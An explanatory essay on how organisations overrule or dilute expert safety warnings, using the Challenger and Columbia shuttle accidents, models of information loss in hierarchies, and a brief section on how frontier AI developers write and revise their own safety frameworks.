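# How Organisations Override Expert Safety Warnings, and How Safety Rules Are Circumvented

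## What can happen to an expert's warning inside an organisation?

Organisations that run dangerous technology employ engineers, testers, inspectors and safety analysts to look for danger. These employees usually cannot stop a launch or a product release on their own. They report what they find to managers, who make the decision and also answer for budgets and delivery dates. After several well-known accidents, investigators found that someone with the right knowledge had seen the problem beforehand and that someone with more authority had gone ahead. In other cases, a written rule covered the hazard, but the company did not follow it or the regulator did not enforce it.

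Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compared three accidents: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In all three, they argue, people inside the organisation raised concerns through the proper channels, and the organisation followed its own procedures in overruling them. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found similar dynamics in every industry. They chose the three accidents for the quality of the records, and there is rarely an inquiry when managers dismiss a warning and nothing goes wrong. The cases therefore show how warnings are overruled, but not how often that ends badly.

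### Why the people who know are seldom the people who decide

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1992) distinguish knowledge by how hard it is to pass on. Prices and quantities are easy to pass on. Jensen and Meckling use the term "specific" for knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as scientific knowledge, practical experience and familiarity with a particular machine. Decisions tend to go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge. To achieve this, an organisation can pass the knowledge to the decision-maker or let someone who has the knowledge decide.

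Giving the expert the decision creates another problem, because the organisation then needs a way to make sure that the expert uses the power for the organisation's ends. Many decisions also require knowledge from several departments. Jensen and Meckling give the example of a new product, which draws on the knowledge of marketing, manufacturing and research staff. Someone has to combine this knowledge, and that person will understand most of it less well than the specialists do.

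Hierarchy also saves experts' time. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys models in which less knowledgeable workers deal with routine problems and pass the hard ones up to people who know more. A safety warning also goes up the hierarchy, but the people sending it know more about the danger than the people receiving it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven, observed that NASA's top managers depended on engineers far below them to analyse risk. The managers knew more than the engineers about schedules, money and other departments, but less about the question in dispute.

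Separation can serve safety as well, if it keeps technical judgement independent of the people responsible for delivery. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised the US Navy's submarine safety programme for this separation. A programme manager there cannot adjust a safety requirement without approval from the separate organisation that has final say over technical requirements. Most experts can only advise, but some inspectors and engineers have stop authority, which means they can halt a launch, test or release without the consent of the managers responsible for delivering it.

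An expert can give advice without transferring the knowledge behind it. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, and they point out that buying a physics book does not meet that test. Sending an e-mail does not meet it either. They add a caution that applies to every accident report: after the event it is obvious which fact mattered and how easily someone could have passed it on, but beforehand it was one of a great many facts, most of which nobody would ever need.

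### Five fates of a warning

In an invented example, a company makes battery packs for electric buses. A test engineer charges forty packs in a cold chamber, and a cell overheats in two of them. The engineer cannot explain the overheating and thinks a pack could catch fire in a depot in winter. A project manager has to deliver the first two hundred packs in three weeks, and an executive signs the release.

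An engineer may never voice a warning, or the warning may weaken on its way to the executive. The people who hear it may reinterpret the result behind it as acceptable. The executive may understand the warning fully and still overrule it. Or the company may punish the engineer for raising it.

**The warning may never be voiced.** An engineer who remembers how the project manager reacted to the last delay may file the data without comment. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) builds on earlier findings that employees are often reluctant to tell their superiors anything that could be taken as negative or threatening. It draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, and the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, reports that staying silent about problems at work is very common.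 Fear is part of the reason, but a sense of powerlessness also played a key role in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

A piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to judge the damage, but managers decided not to seek them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an e-mail calling that decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Rocha had already asked a manager for the images, but only the unsent e-mail made plain how serious he thought the matter was.

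Whether a junior employee speaks up depends partly on what colleagues consider legitimate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, describes safety culture as a frame that lets a junior pilot or operator override a senior one. It also warns against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system.

**Weakened on the way up.** Suppose the engineer does write, "Two packs overheated, we don't know why, please don't ship yet." The project manager's weekly report to the executive has one line for cold-weather testing, which reads "95% pass rate, follow-up under way". The line is true, but it gives the executive no reason to look further. In the Columbia case, the engineers' damage briefing took forty minutes even after cuts to fit the schedule. At the senior managers' meeting it was a three-minute item, and the Columbia Accident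 Investigation Board found that the uncertainties had been lost by then.

Division of labour and reporting lines can keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, applies the term to poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration.

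**The risk can be reinterpreted as acceptable.** This time the executive hears everything and asks how earlier packs behaved. Last year's model also occasionally had a cell overheat, but none of those packs burned. The company classifies such results as "known thermal variation", and it puts the two new ones in the same category. If four packs in forty overheat next year, that will look like a small change from what the company already considers normal.

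Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal results that once counted as signs of danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how this happened at NASA. Foam was never meant to hit the shuttle, so the first strike violated the design. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, so flights continued. That decision became a precedent. NASA treated later strikes as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted, and the range of damage it considered tolerable stretched with each one, like an "elastic waistband". NASA had a formal label, "in-family", for anomalies that fell within past experience.

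Engineers took part in this as much as managers did, so the story of a lone expert against a reckless boss fits poorly. It can happen without anyone knowingly taking an undue risk. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) quotes Vaughan's conclusion that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

An **override** is a decision by someone with authority to proceed despite a safety warning that reached them. For example, an executive reads an engineer's note, accepts that a fire is possible, weighs it against the penalty for late delivery, and ships the product. In practice, overriding a warning can be hard to distinguish from reinterpreting it, because an executive who wants to ship has a motive to find the warning unconvincing. An override isn't always a mistake, since engineers raise many concerns and the executive may know something the engineer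 doesn't.

Two more terms help describe how overrides happen. Production pressure is the influence of schedules, budgets and competitors on safety decisions. SKYbrary's *Commercial Pressures* (2022), an aviation-safety reference page, notes that it can come from above or be self-imposed, when staff act on what they think the business culture requires. The burden of proof lies with whichever side must make its case before a decision, either those who say the step is safe or those who say it is not.

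At the battery company, the decision could depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Two unexplained failures are enough to hold the release if packs must be shown to be safe before they ship. But if packs ship unless someone shows them to be dangerous, the engineer has three weeks to prove a fire hazard from two data points. Columbia's engineers faced an extreme version of the second rule. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the photographs without telling them how, and only the photographs could have shown the damage that would have justified the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA "inverted this burden of proof". Barkett and colleagues see a general tendency for production pressure to gradually shift the burden onto whoever is arguing for caution.

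**The company punishes the warning's author.** It moves the engineer to another project, writes a bad review, or finds a reason for dismissal. Punishment can accompany any of the other outcomes, even a successful warning if the delay was expensive. Much of the damage probably comes later, because colleagues who see the punishment may be less willing to raise warnings themselves.

The evidence that organisations punish people for giving warnings is thinner. *Can Organizational Practices Inadvertently Silence Potential Whistleblowers?* (2016) linked fear of retaliation to the withholding of safety information among 178 workers in mining, manufacturing and petrochemicals. Some workers may keep quiet even when they get on well with their supervisor. But the survey measured fear of retaliation, not how often employers retaliate. The Columbia inquiry describes only a response milder than punishment.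 When staff at the Kennedy Space Center sent a request for images straight to the Defense Department, managers cancelled it and apologised for the breach of "proper channels", and NASA administrators promised corrective action to prevent a repeat.

Which of the five has occurred matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A confidential hotline might help an engineer who is afraid to speak up, but it won't help when an executive has heard the whole case and disagrees.

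### Where a safety rule can fail

Rules need a similar distinction between what the text requires, what the company does, what the regulator checks and what the regulator punishes. A rule can fail at any of these points. Suppose the law in the bus company's country requires every new battery pack to pass a cold-charging test before sale.

The *text* of a safety rule may be too weak, so that an organisation can comply in full and still carry the risk. The rule might set the test at 0 °C when buses charge outdoors at −15 °C, or it might allow exemptions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's requirements were clearly documented but easier to waive than the Navy's. The shuttle programme tracked 4,222 hazards in its most critical class, where a failure would mean the loss of vehicle and crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been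 reviewed in ten years.

The company's *conduct* may depart from the rule. It can skip the test, as the managers of Columbia's last mission skipped the daily meetings that NASA's regulations called for. It can also use creative compliance, meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, it might keep its battery packs warm overnight and start the test as soon as they enter the cold chamber, before the cells have cooled.

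*Checking* fails when the regulator reads the certificate but never sees the test, or has nobody who understands the chemistry. Under delegated certification, the regulator lets a company's own employees check compliance on its behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing. In regulatory capture, a regulator gradually comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of the industry it oversees. Internal checks can also lack independence. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one safety official held posts at several levels of the organisation at once and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

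*Punishment* may be absent or too small to matter. If the battery company has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €1 million, its expected penalty is €100,000. If the test would cause a three-week delay costing €600,000, a company that considers only money will skip it. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody bears it. At NASA, everyone responsible signed off flight readiness reviews by consensus, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed made no one accountable.

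Engineers would recognise this as a control problem. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, lists what any controller needs, human or automated: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. A well-drafted rule gives a regulator a goal, but the regulator also needs inspectors to observe whether the rule is followed and the power to fine those who break it. An inspector's report of a skipped test is itself an expert's warning inside an organisation, so the same things can happen to it.

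### Why AI developers raise both problems

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ most of the experts on their own systems. Barkett and colleagues argue that this is because people acquire the expertise by building the systems. A warning is therefore likely to start inside the company, and outsiders are poorly placed to judge it. One way to narrow this gap in knowledge is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

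The developers also write many of the rules they follow. A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards each requires. The company that drafts and publishes the framework usually also runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some companies have revised their frameworks when models crossed earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. These revisions could be sensible updates or a way to avoid the original limits, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which, because audits of how AI organisations manage safety are uncommon. The frameworks also offer limited reassurance about how warnings are handled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers'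 frameworks and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. The twelve frameworks' provisions for staff who want to speak up varied widely, and those of Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, were arguably the strongest.

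## Did managers overrule the engineers before the Challenger launch?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold, but their managers reversed the recommendation before midnight. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, reconstructs the evening nearly hour by hour from testimony.

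### How the joint worked and why cold mattered

Workers assembled each booster at the launch site by stacking steel segments. A metal tongue (the tang) around the bottom of one segment slid into a channel (the clevis) around the top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to seal it. Putty on the inner side was meant to keep the burning gas off the rubber.

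At ignition, the gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis. This had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the same pressure was bending the joint open. The Rogers Commission calculated that the gap at the primary ring of the lowest joint widened by about 0.029 inches. If the ring moved too late, gas could escape past it (engineers called this "blow-by") and eat into the rubber ("erosion"). The secondary ring was a backup, but it might no longer touch the metal once the joint had bent far enough.

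Cold makes the ring seal more slowly. After being squashed in its groove, a cold ring returns slowly to its round shape, so it may lose contact as the gap opens. The grease around it also stiffens. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

After the accident, investigators tested O-rings in small rigs. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the average in the joint that failed, the rings did not seal at 25°F (−4°C), were unreliable in the forties and fifties, and sealed consistently only at 55°F (13°C). When the starting gap was 0.020 inches, they mostly sealed even at 25°F. Cold was therefore most dangerous when the fit was tight, which may be one reason the damage on earlier flights had looked so erratic.

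### Nine years of accepted damage

The joint had worried engineers since 1977, when a pressure test showed that it bent open under load instead of closing, as Thiokol had expected. The strongest objections then came from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. The second was copied to George Hardy, then Marshall's booster manager, who would argue against the engineers' objections in 1986.

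On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, though the design allowed for no contact between the gas and the ring. It was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in one of these joints, but flights continued. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. Flights still continued, and Lawrence Mulloy, who had just taken over the booster project at Marshall, later defended this by pointing to the Titan rocket, which had flown some 70 times with a single O-ring in a similar joint. The Titan's joint differed in ways that probably mattered, including a tighter fit between the layers of insulation.

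The Commission found that NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as the damage recurred. In 1985 inspectors found that the primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had reached the secondary ring. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, knew of the constraint or the waivers.

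Some engineers had stopped accepting the damage by then. The Rogers Commission's *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) include a July 1985 memo from Boisjoly to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". In August his colleague Arnold Thompson recommended that flights stop until Thiokol had doubled the squeeze on the rings, but he never received a formal answer. In October Boisjoly complained that the team working on the seals could not get equipment, because each purchase request went through six to eight people.

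### The evening of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called the engineers together and then phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald obtained a newer forecast of 26°F (−3°C) for the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. On earlier flights, the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C). McDonald told Utah to recommend a minimum temperature, and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

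Thiokol's engineers explained their concern in a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter up to Aldrich's level.

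The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Many of Thiokol's charts were handwritten because there had been no time to type them. Lund presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not go against the engineers.

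Hardy, by now Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy said the data did not change the reasoning on which the shuttle had been flying. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Under such a rule, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April. He could not later remember exactly when he had made the remark about April, and doubted that anyone in Utah had heard it.

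Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line so that Thiokol could talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through to them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. The managers relied on tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians had cut out pieces up to 0.125 inches deep. They concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position to seal if the primary failed. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision without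 polling the engineers.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone had comments, and nobody spoke. The Utah group had held its discussion off the line, so people at the NASA sites did not hear how strongly Boisjoly and Thompson still objected. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. McDonald then gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and storms driving away the booster recovery ships. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz told him these issues were not his concern but said they would pass them on.

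Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the O-ring matter belonged at his level and had been resolved there. The next morning an ice inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster, where the joint later failed. The team did not report the reading, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. The air had warmed to 36°F (2°C) when Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., still 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to the Commission's findings as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

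| Who | Role | What they knew before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, Lund, Kilminster, Wiggins | Thiokol executives | The engineers' full case and their continuing objections |
| Mulloy, Hardy, Reinartz | Marshall managers | The original recommendation and its reversal, but not the argument in between |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | That some at Thiokol had opposed launching below 53°F, and that the issue was settled |
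| Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

### How good was the engineers' evidence?

Thiokol's engineers had bench tests showing that cold rubber sprang back slowly. They also had evidence from the January 1985 flight, the coldest launch before Challenger, when the O-rings were at 53°F. In two joints on that flight, gas had got past the primary ring and blackened the grease behind it, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. This was the worst such leak, known as blow-by, that the engineers had seen.

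NASA's managers had reasonable replies. A flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by at 75°F (24°C). Ground firings in air as cold as 36°F had shown none, and O-rings in a test device had sealed at 30°F. McDonald answered that the ground-test motors had stood in a heated building until about six hours before firing, and that workers had repaired the motors' putty by hand. But Boisjoly could not put numbers on his concern when asked, though he and Thompson had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October. McDonald himself told the Rogers Commission that "a lot of the data was inconclusive".

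The proposed 53°F limit was also easy to attack. It was the lowest temperature the engineers had experience with, but they had no evidence that the seals began to fail there. McDonald said he could see why NASA disputed that number, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F.

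The flight records offered a better argument. The dispute over temperature had focused on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, and from those alone temperature seemed to make little difference. The Rogers Commission later printed two graphs, one of the flights with O-ring damage and one of all flights. Only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had shown damage, while every colder launch had. Leaving out the undamaged flights, which were all warm, hid this pattern.

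In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) examined what NASA could have learned from the full launch record. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of an event changes with another quantity, to the 23 earlier launches with usable data, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the figure they used for the launch, and at least a 2% chance if NASA had waited for 60°F. These estimates should be treated with some caution because no earlier launch had taken place anywhere near 31°F, so the model had to extrapolate a long way. The statisticians were also working after the accident, when they already knew to look at temperature.

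Even so, 13% is a very high risk of killing a crew, though well short of proof that the joint would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, made a similar point to Boisjoly at the hearings. Five of the boosters' six joints held, so an engineer who had "proved" that the seals would fail would have been wrong about those five. No honest analysis could have helped the engineers if they had to prove that the launch would end in disaster, but the same figures should have stopped it if NASA had to show that it was safe.

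Waiting for warmer weather would have meant a comparatively short delay. McDonald had suggested launching late in the afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F. NASA staff told him they had considered and rejected this because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site. Another participant expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday, two days later. Mulloy's worry about waiting until April only makes sense if he was thinking of a permanent rule.

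NASA had no agreed figure for launch risk. In a personal appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the odds of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one shuttle. The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were far too few to show which estimate was more accurate, but by 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced part of the problem to NASA's resistance to calculating such probabilities. Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, told the magazine that "statistics don't count for anything".

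### A flawed decision, or a normal one?

The Rogers Commission blamed the way NASA and Thiokol made the decision. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that the people who approved the launch were "highly unlikely" to have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the verdict was that managers who knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous failed to prevent a predictable accident.

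In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued instead that the participants had followed NASA's rules. Engineers and managers had spent years analysing O-ring erosion, declaring it acceptable and recording that judgement in official reviews. In her account, the managers sincerely believed by January 1986 that the joint had a margin of safety, and Thiokol's argument against launching did not meet the standard of evidence NASA normally demanded. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have helped much. Her book developed the ideas of normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy, which others have since applied to AI companies.

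The testimony supports Vaughan on several points. Boisjoly opposed the launch to the end, but he told the Rogers Commission that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to take an engineer's input and decide. McDonald objected to press reports that his supervisor had overruled him, saying "He didn't overrule me." He had chosen not to sign because he thought the engineers with the data should make the recommendation. He had been "absolutely positive" that his concerns would reach the top through the usual channels. Boisjoly reused his main chart that night unchanged from an earlier presentation, and it included the reasons for continuing to fly. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system meant to report anomalies to Aldrich never flagged it.

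But the rules were less clear than Vaughan's account requires. Aldrich testified that programme requirements told managers to bring critical problems to him and to headquarters. The doubt that Marshall's managers discussed concerned a joint on NASA's list of most critical parts, so they complied only if it no longer counted as a critical problem once they had talked it through. Normalisation also explains the acceptance of erosion better than the acceptance of cold. Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying within the range of past experience, and he objected because this launch would be outside that range.

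The burden of proof had also changed. At many earlier reviews, NASA had made McDonald justify every small defect in Thiokol's hardware. At this one, he said, "I didn't have to prove that I was ready to fly." Lund, who dropped his objection to the launch, said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," though he did not notice the change until several days later. Hardy thought the discussion was no different from many others, and Mason said NASA's strong language had made little difference to him. But Lund's account is hard to dismiss, because he was explaining his own reversal and the explanation did not reflect well on him.

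The Commission's explanation has weak points too. The claim that the managers meant to please a customer is an inference, although Thiokol certainly depended on NASA and McDonald had been at Marshall that week to negotiate another contract. Lund and Mason remembered an unemotional discussion that ended in a judgement call.

Better communication might not have stopped the launch. Thomas and Lucas both said they would have objected had they known what they later learned, but they said so a month after the accident had killed seven people. On the morning of the launch, Aldrich heard doubts from another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew). Rockwell was worried that ice from the launch pad could damage the orbiter, and one of its executives told the 9 a.m. meeting that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich asked NASA's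 own engineers, who recommended going ahead, and he did. The Commission found Rockwell's message ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it observed that NASA again seemed to want proof of danger. Aldrich might have treated Thiokol's original recommendation differently, because it was a plain "no", but his response to Rockwell suggests that Marshall's managers were not the only ones who wanted such proof.

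The answer depends on which managers one means. Thiokol's executives overrode their engineers. They heard the whole objection from the people who understood it best, and went ahead. Their reasoning rested partly on reinterpreting the evidence, but Boisjoly and Thompson were in the room telling them the reinterpretation was wrong. Marshall's managers never formally overrode anyone, since they said they would not launch without Thiokol's agreement, but they pressed for a different answer and accepted it when it came. The warning never reached Aldrich and Moore, so they could not have overridden it. Vaughan's theory explains well why the managers found the engineers unconvincing, but the Commission is more persuasive on why the disagreement went no higher than Marshall.

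### Columbia: the same agency, seventeen years later

The loss of the shuttle Columbia is close to a second test of the two explanations. Foam hit its wing 81.9 seconds after launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the inquiries into both accidents, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its report to comparing the two accidents.

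Foam from the same part of the fuel tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. As with the O-rings, a near miss came shortly before the disaster, when a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters in October 2002. NASA had always logged such events as in-flight anomalies, but this time managers gave the problem a lower status and let the deadline for dealing with it slip until after Columbia's flight. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 space station deadline, with no slack left in the schedule.

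After Columbia's launch, engineers at several NASA centres began working on the foam strike without waiting for instructions. Managers refused them images of the wing, so the engineers fell back on a computer model called Crater and applied it to an impact 400 times outside its validated limits. They reported the result as uncertain, but the manager who passed it on thought it was rigorous. By then the team was demoralised and left a slide about the need for better images out of its presentation.

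When Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers stayed silent, much as Thiokol's engineers had when Reinartz asked in 1986. Ham was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the 1986 conference call, and in 2003 they attended the meetings and agreed.

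Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol and NASA had one evening to decide, with a fixed list of participants and a format borrowed from formal launch reviews. Columbia's engineers had days, and they talked freely by e-mail and in working groups. The managers were different too. Engineers failed to sway managers in both cases, which makes it harder to blame a rushed meeting or a few individuals and favours an organisational explanation like Vaughan's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. Many of the reforms made after 1986 had lapsed as budgets shrank and work moved to contractors. The Board still held individuals responsible for what they did. Its comparison of the two accidents is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, though, because it relied on her book for much of its account of Challenger.

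The warnings before Challenger and Columbia differed. The board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one Boisjoly and his colleagues had left about O-rings. Thiokol's engineers had also specifically asked for a launch at 53°F or above, and their managers knew exactly what they were rejecting. Columbia's engineers could only ask for a closer look at the wing, because they did not yet know how badly it was damaged.

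## Why do warnings lose force as they move up a hierarchy?

Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, but their objection got no further than the managers at Marshall. Warnings can fade like this even when everybody in the chain means well, because each person passes on a shorter version of what they heard. People also slant their reports to get the decision they want or to please whoever rates their work, and some say nothing. Economists have modelled this slanting, while most of the evidence on silence comes from psychologists, who have used staged phone calls, surveys and cockpit recordings.

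### Loss at each handover

Suppose a report passes through six people on its way to the top, and each passes on half of what they received. Only (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, of the original content arrives. Even if there are only five handovers and each preserves 90% of the content, about 59% (0.9⁵) arrives.

These percentages are illustrative, and taken literally they make summarising look worse than it is. A 64-page test report can be cut to one page without harm if that page keeps the recommendation not to ship. The 90% is more useful as the chance that each manager passes the warning on at all. A warning that has to go through five managers then reaches the top 59% of the time. If the organisation adds a second, independent route of the same length, the warning gets through by at least one route about 83% of the time. Cutting the original route from five handovers to two achieves almost the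 same (81%). A second route helps less if the people along it have the same deadline and boss as those on the first.

The economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs both wrote about this problem in the 1960s. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up. Random errors might cancel out, but Downs assumed that officials act at least partly out of self-interest. Some, whom he called "climbers", want promotion, and others, "conservers", want to keep what they have. He concluded that people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already thought. He also expected the officials who draw up options to play down uncertainty, especially when time is short.

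Columbia fits this description well, since the engineers' uncertainties had vanished by the time the senior managers met. But Downs offered hypotheses without data, and he was writing mainly about government agencies and other bodies that don't sell their output. Accident inquiries can't supply the missing data, because they rarely cover warnings that arrived intact. Downs also concluded, and the arithmetic supports him, that senior officials need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle layers, even if these look wasteful, to find out how much the official channel distorts information.

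### When the expert and the boss want different things

An expert who talks directly to the decision-maker can still fail to get a precise message across. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Economists call such models "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't check it.

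In the battery company example, suppose the danger of a fire is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the engineer knows it. The executive wants precautions that exactly match the danger, so a danger of 0.5 calls for precautions of 0.5. The engineer is more cautious and wants precautions higher by some amount b. Each of them dislikes a level of precaution in proportion to the square of its distance from the level they want.

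If the executive believed any number the engineer gave, an engineer who wanted more precautions than the executive did would overstate the danger. The executive knows this and discounts the number, so exact reports stop being credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the engineer can then credibly report only which range the danger falls in, using a few broad labels such as "minor" and "serious". The executive responds to each label with precautions suited to the middle of its range.

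The labels hold only if an engineer whose finding falls exactly on the border between two of them is indifferent about which to use. Each interval must then be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length L, the lengths of N intervals add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N labels are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Difference b | Largest N that fits | Next N up | What the labels cover |
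|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 (gives 0.6) | 4 (gives 1.2) | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 (gives 0.4) | 3 (gives 1.2) | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 (gives 0) | 2 (gives exactly 1) | 0 to 1, so the report carries no information |

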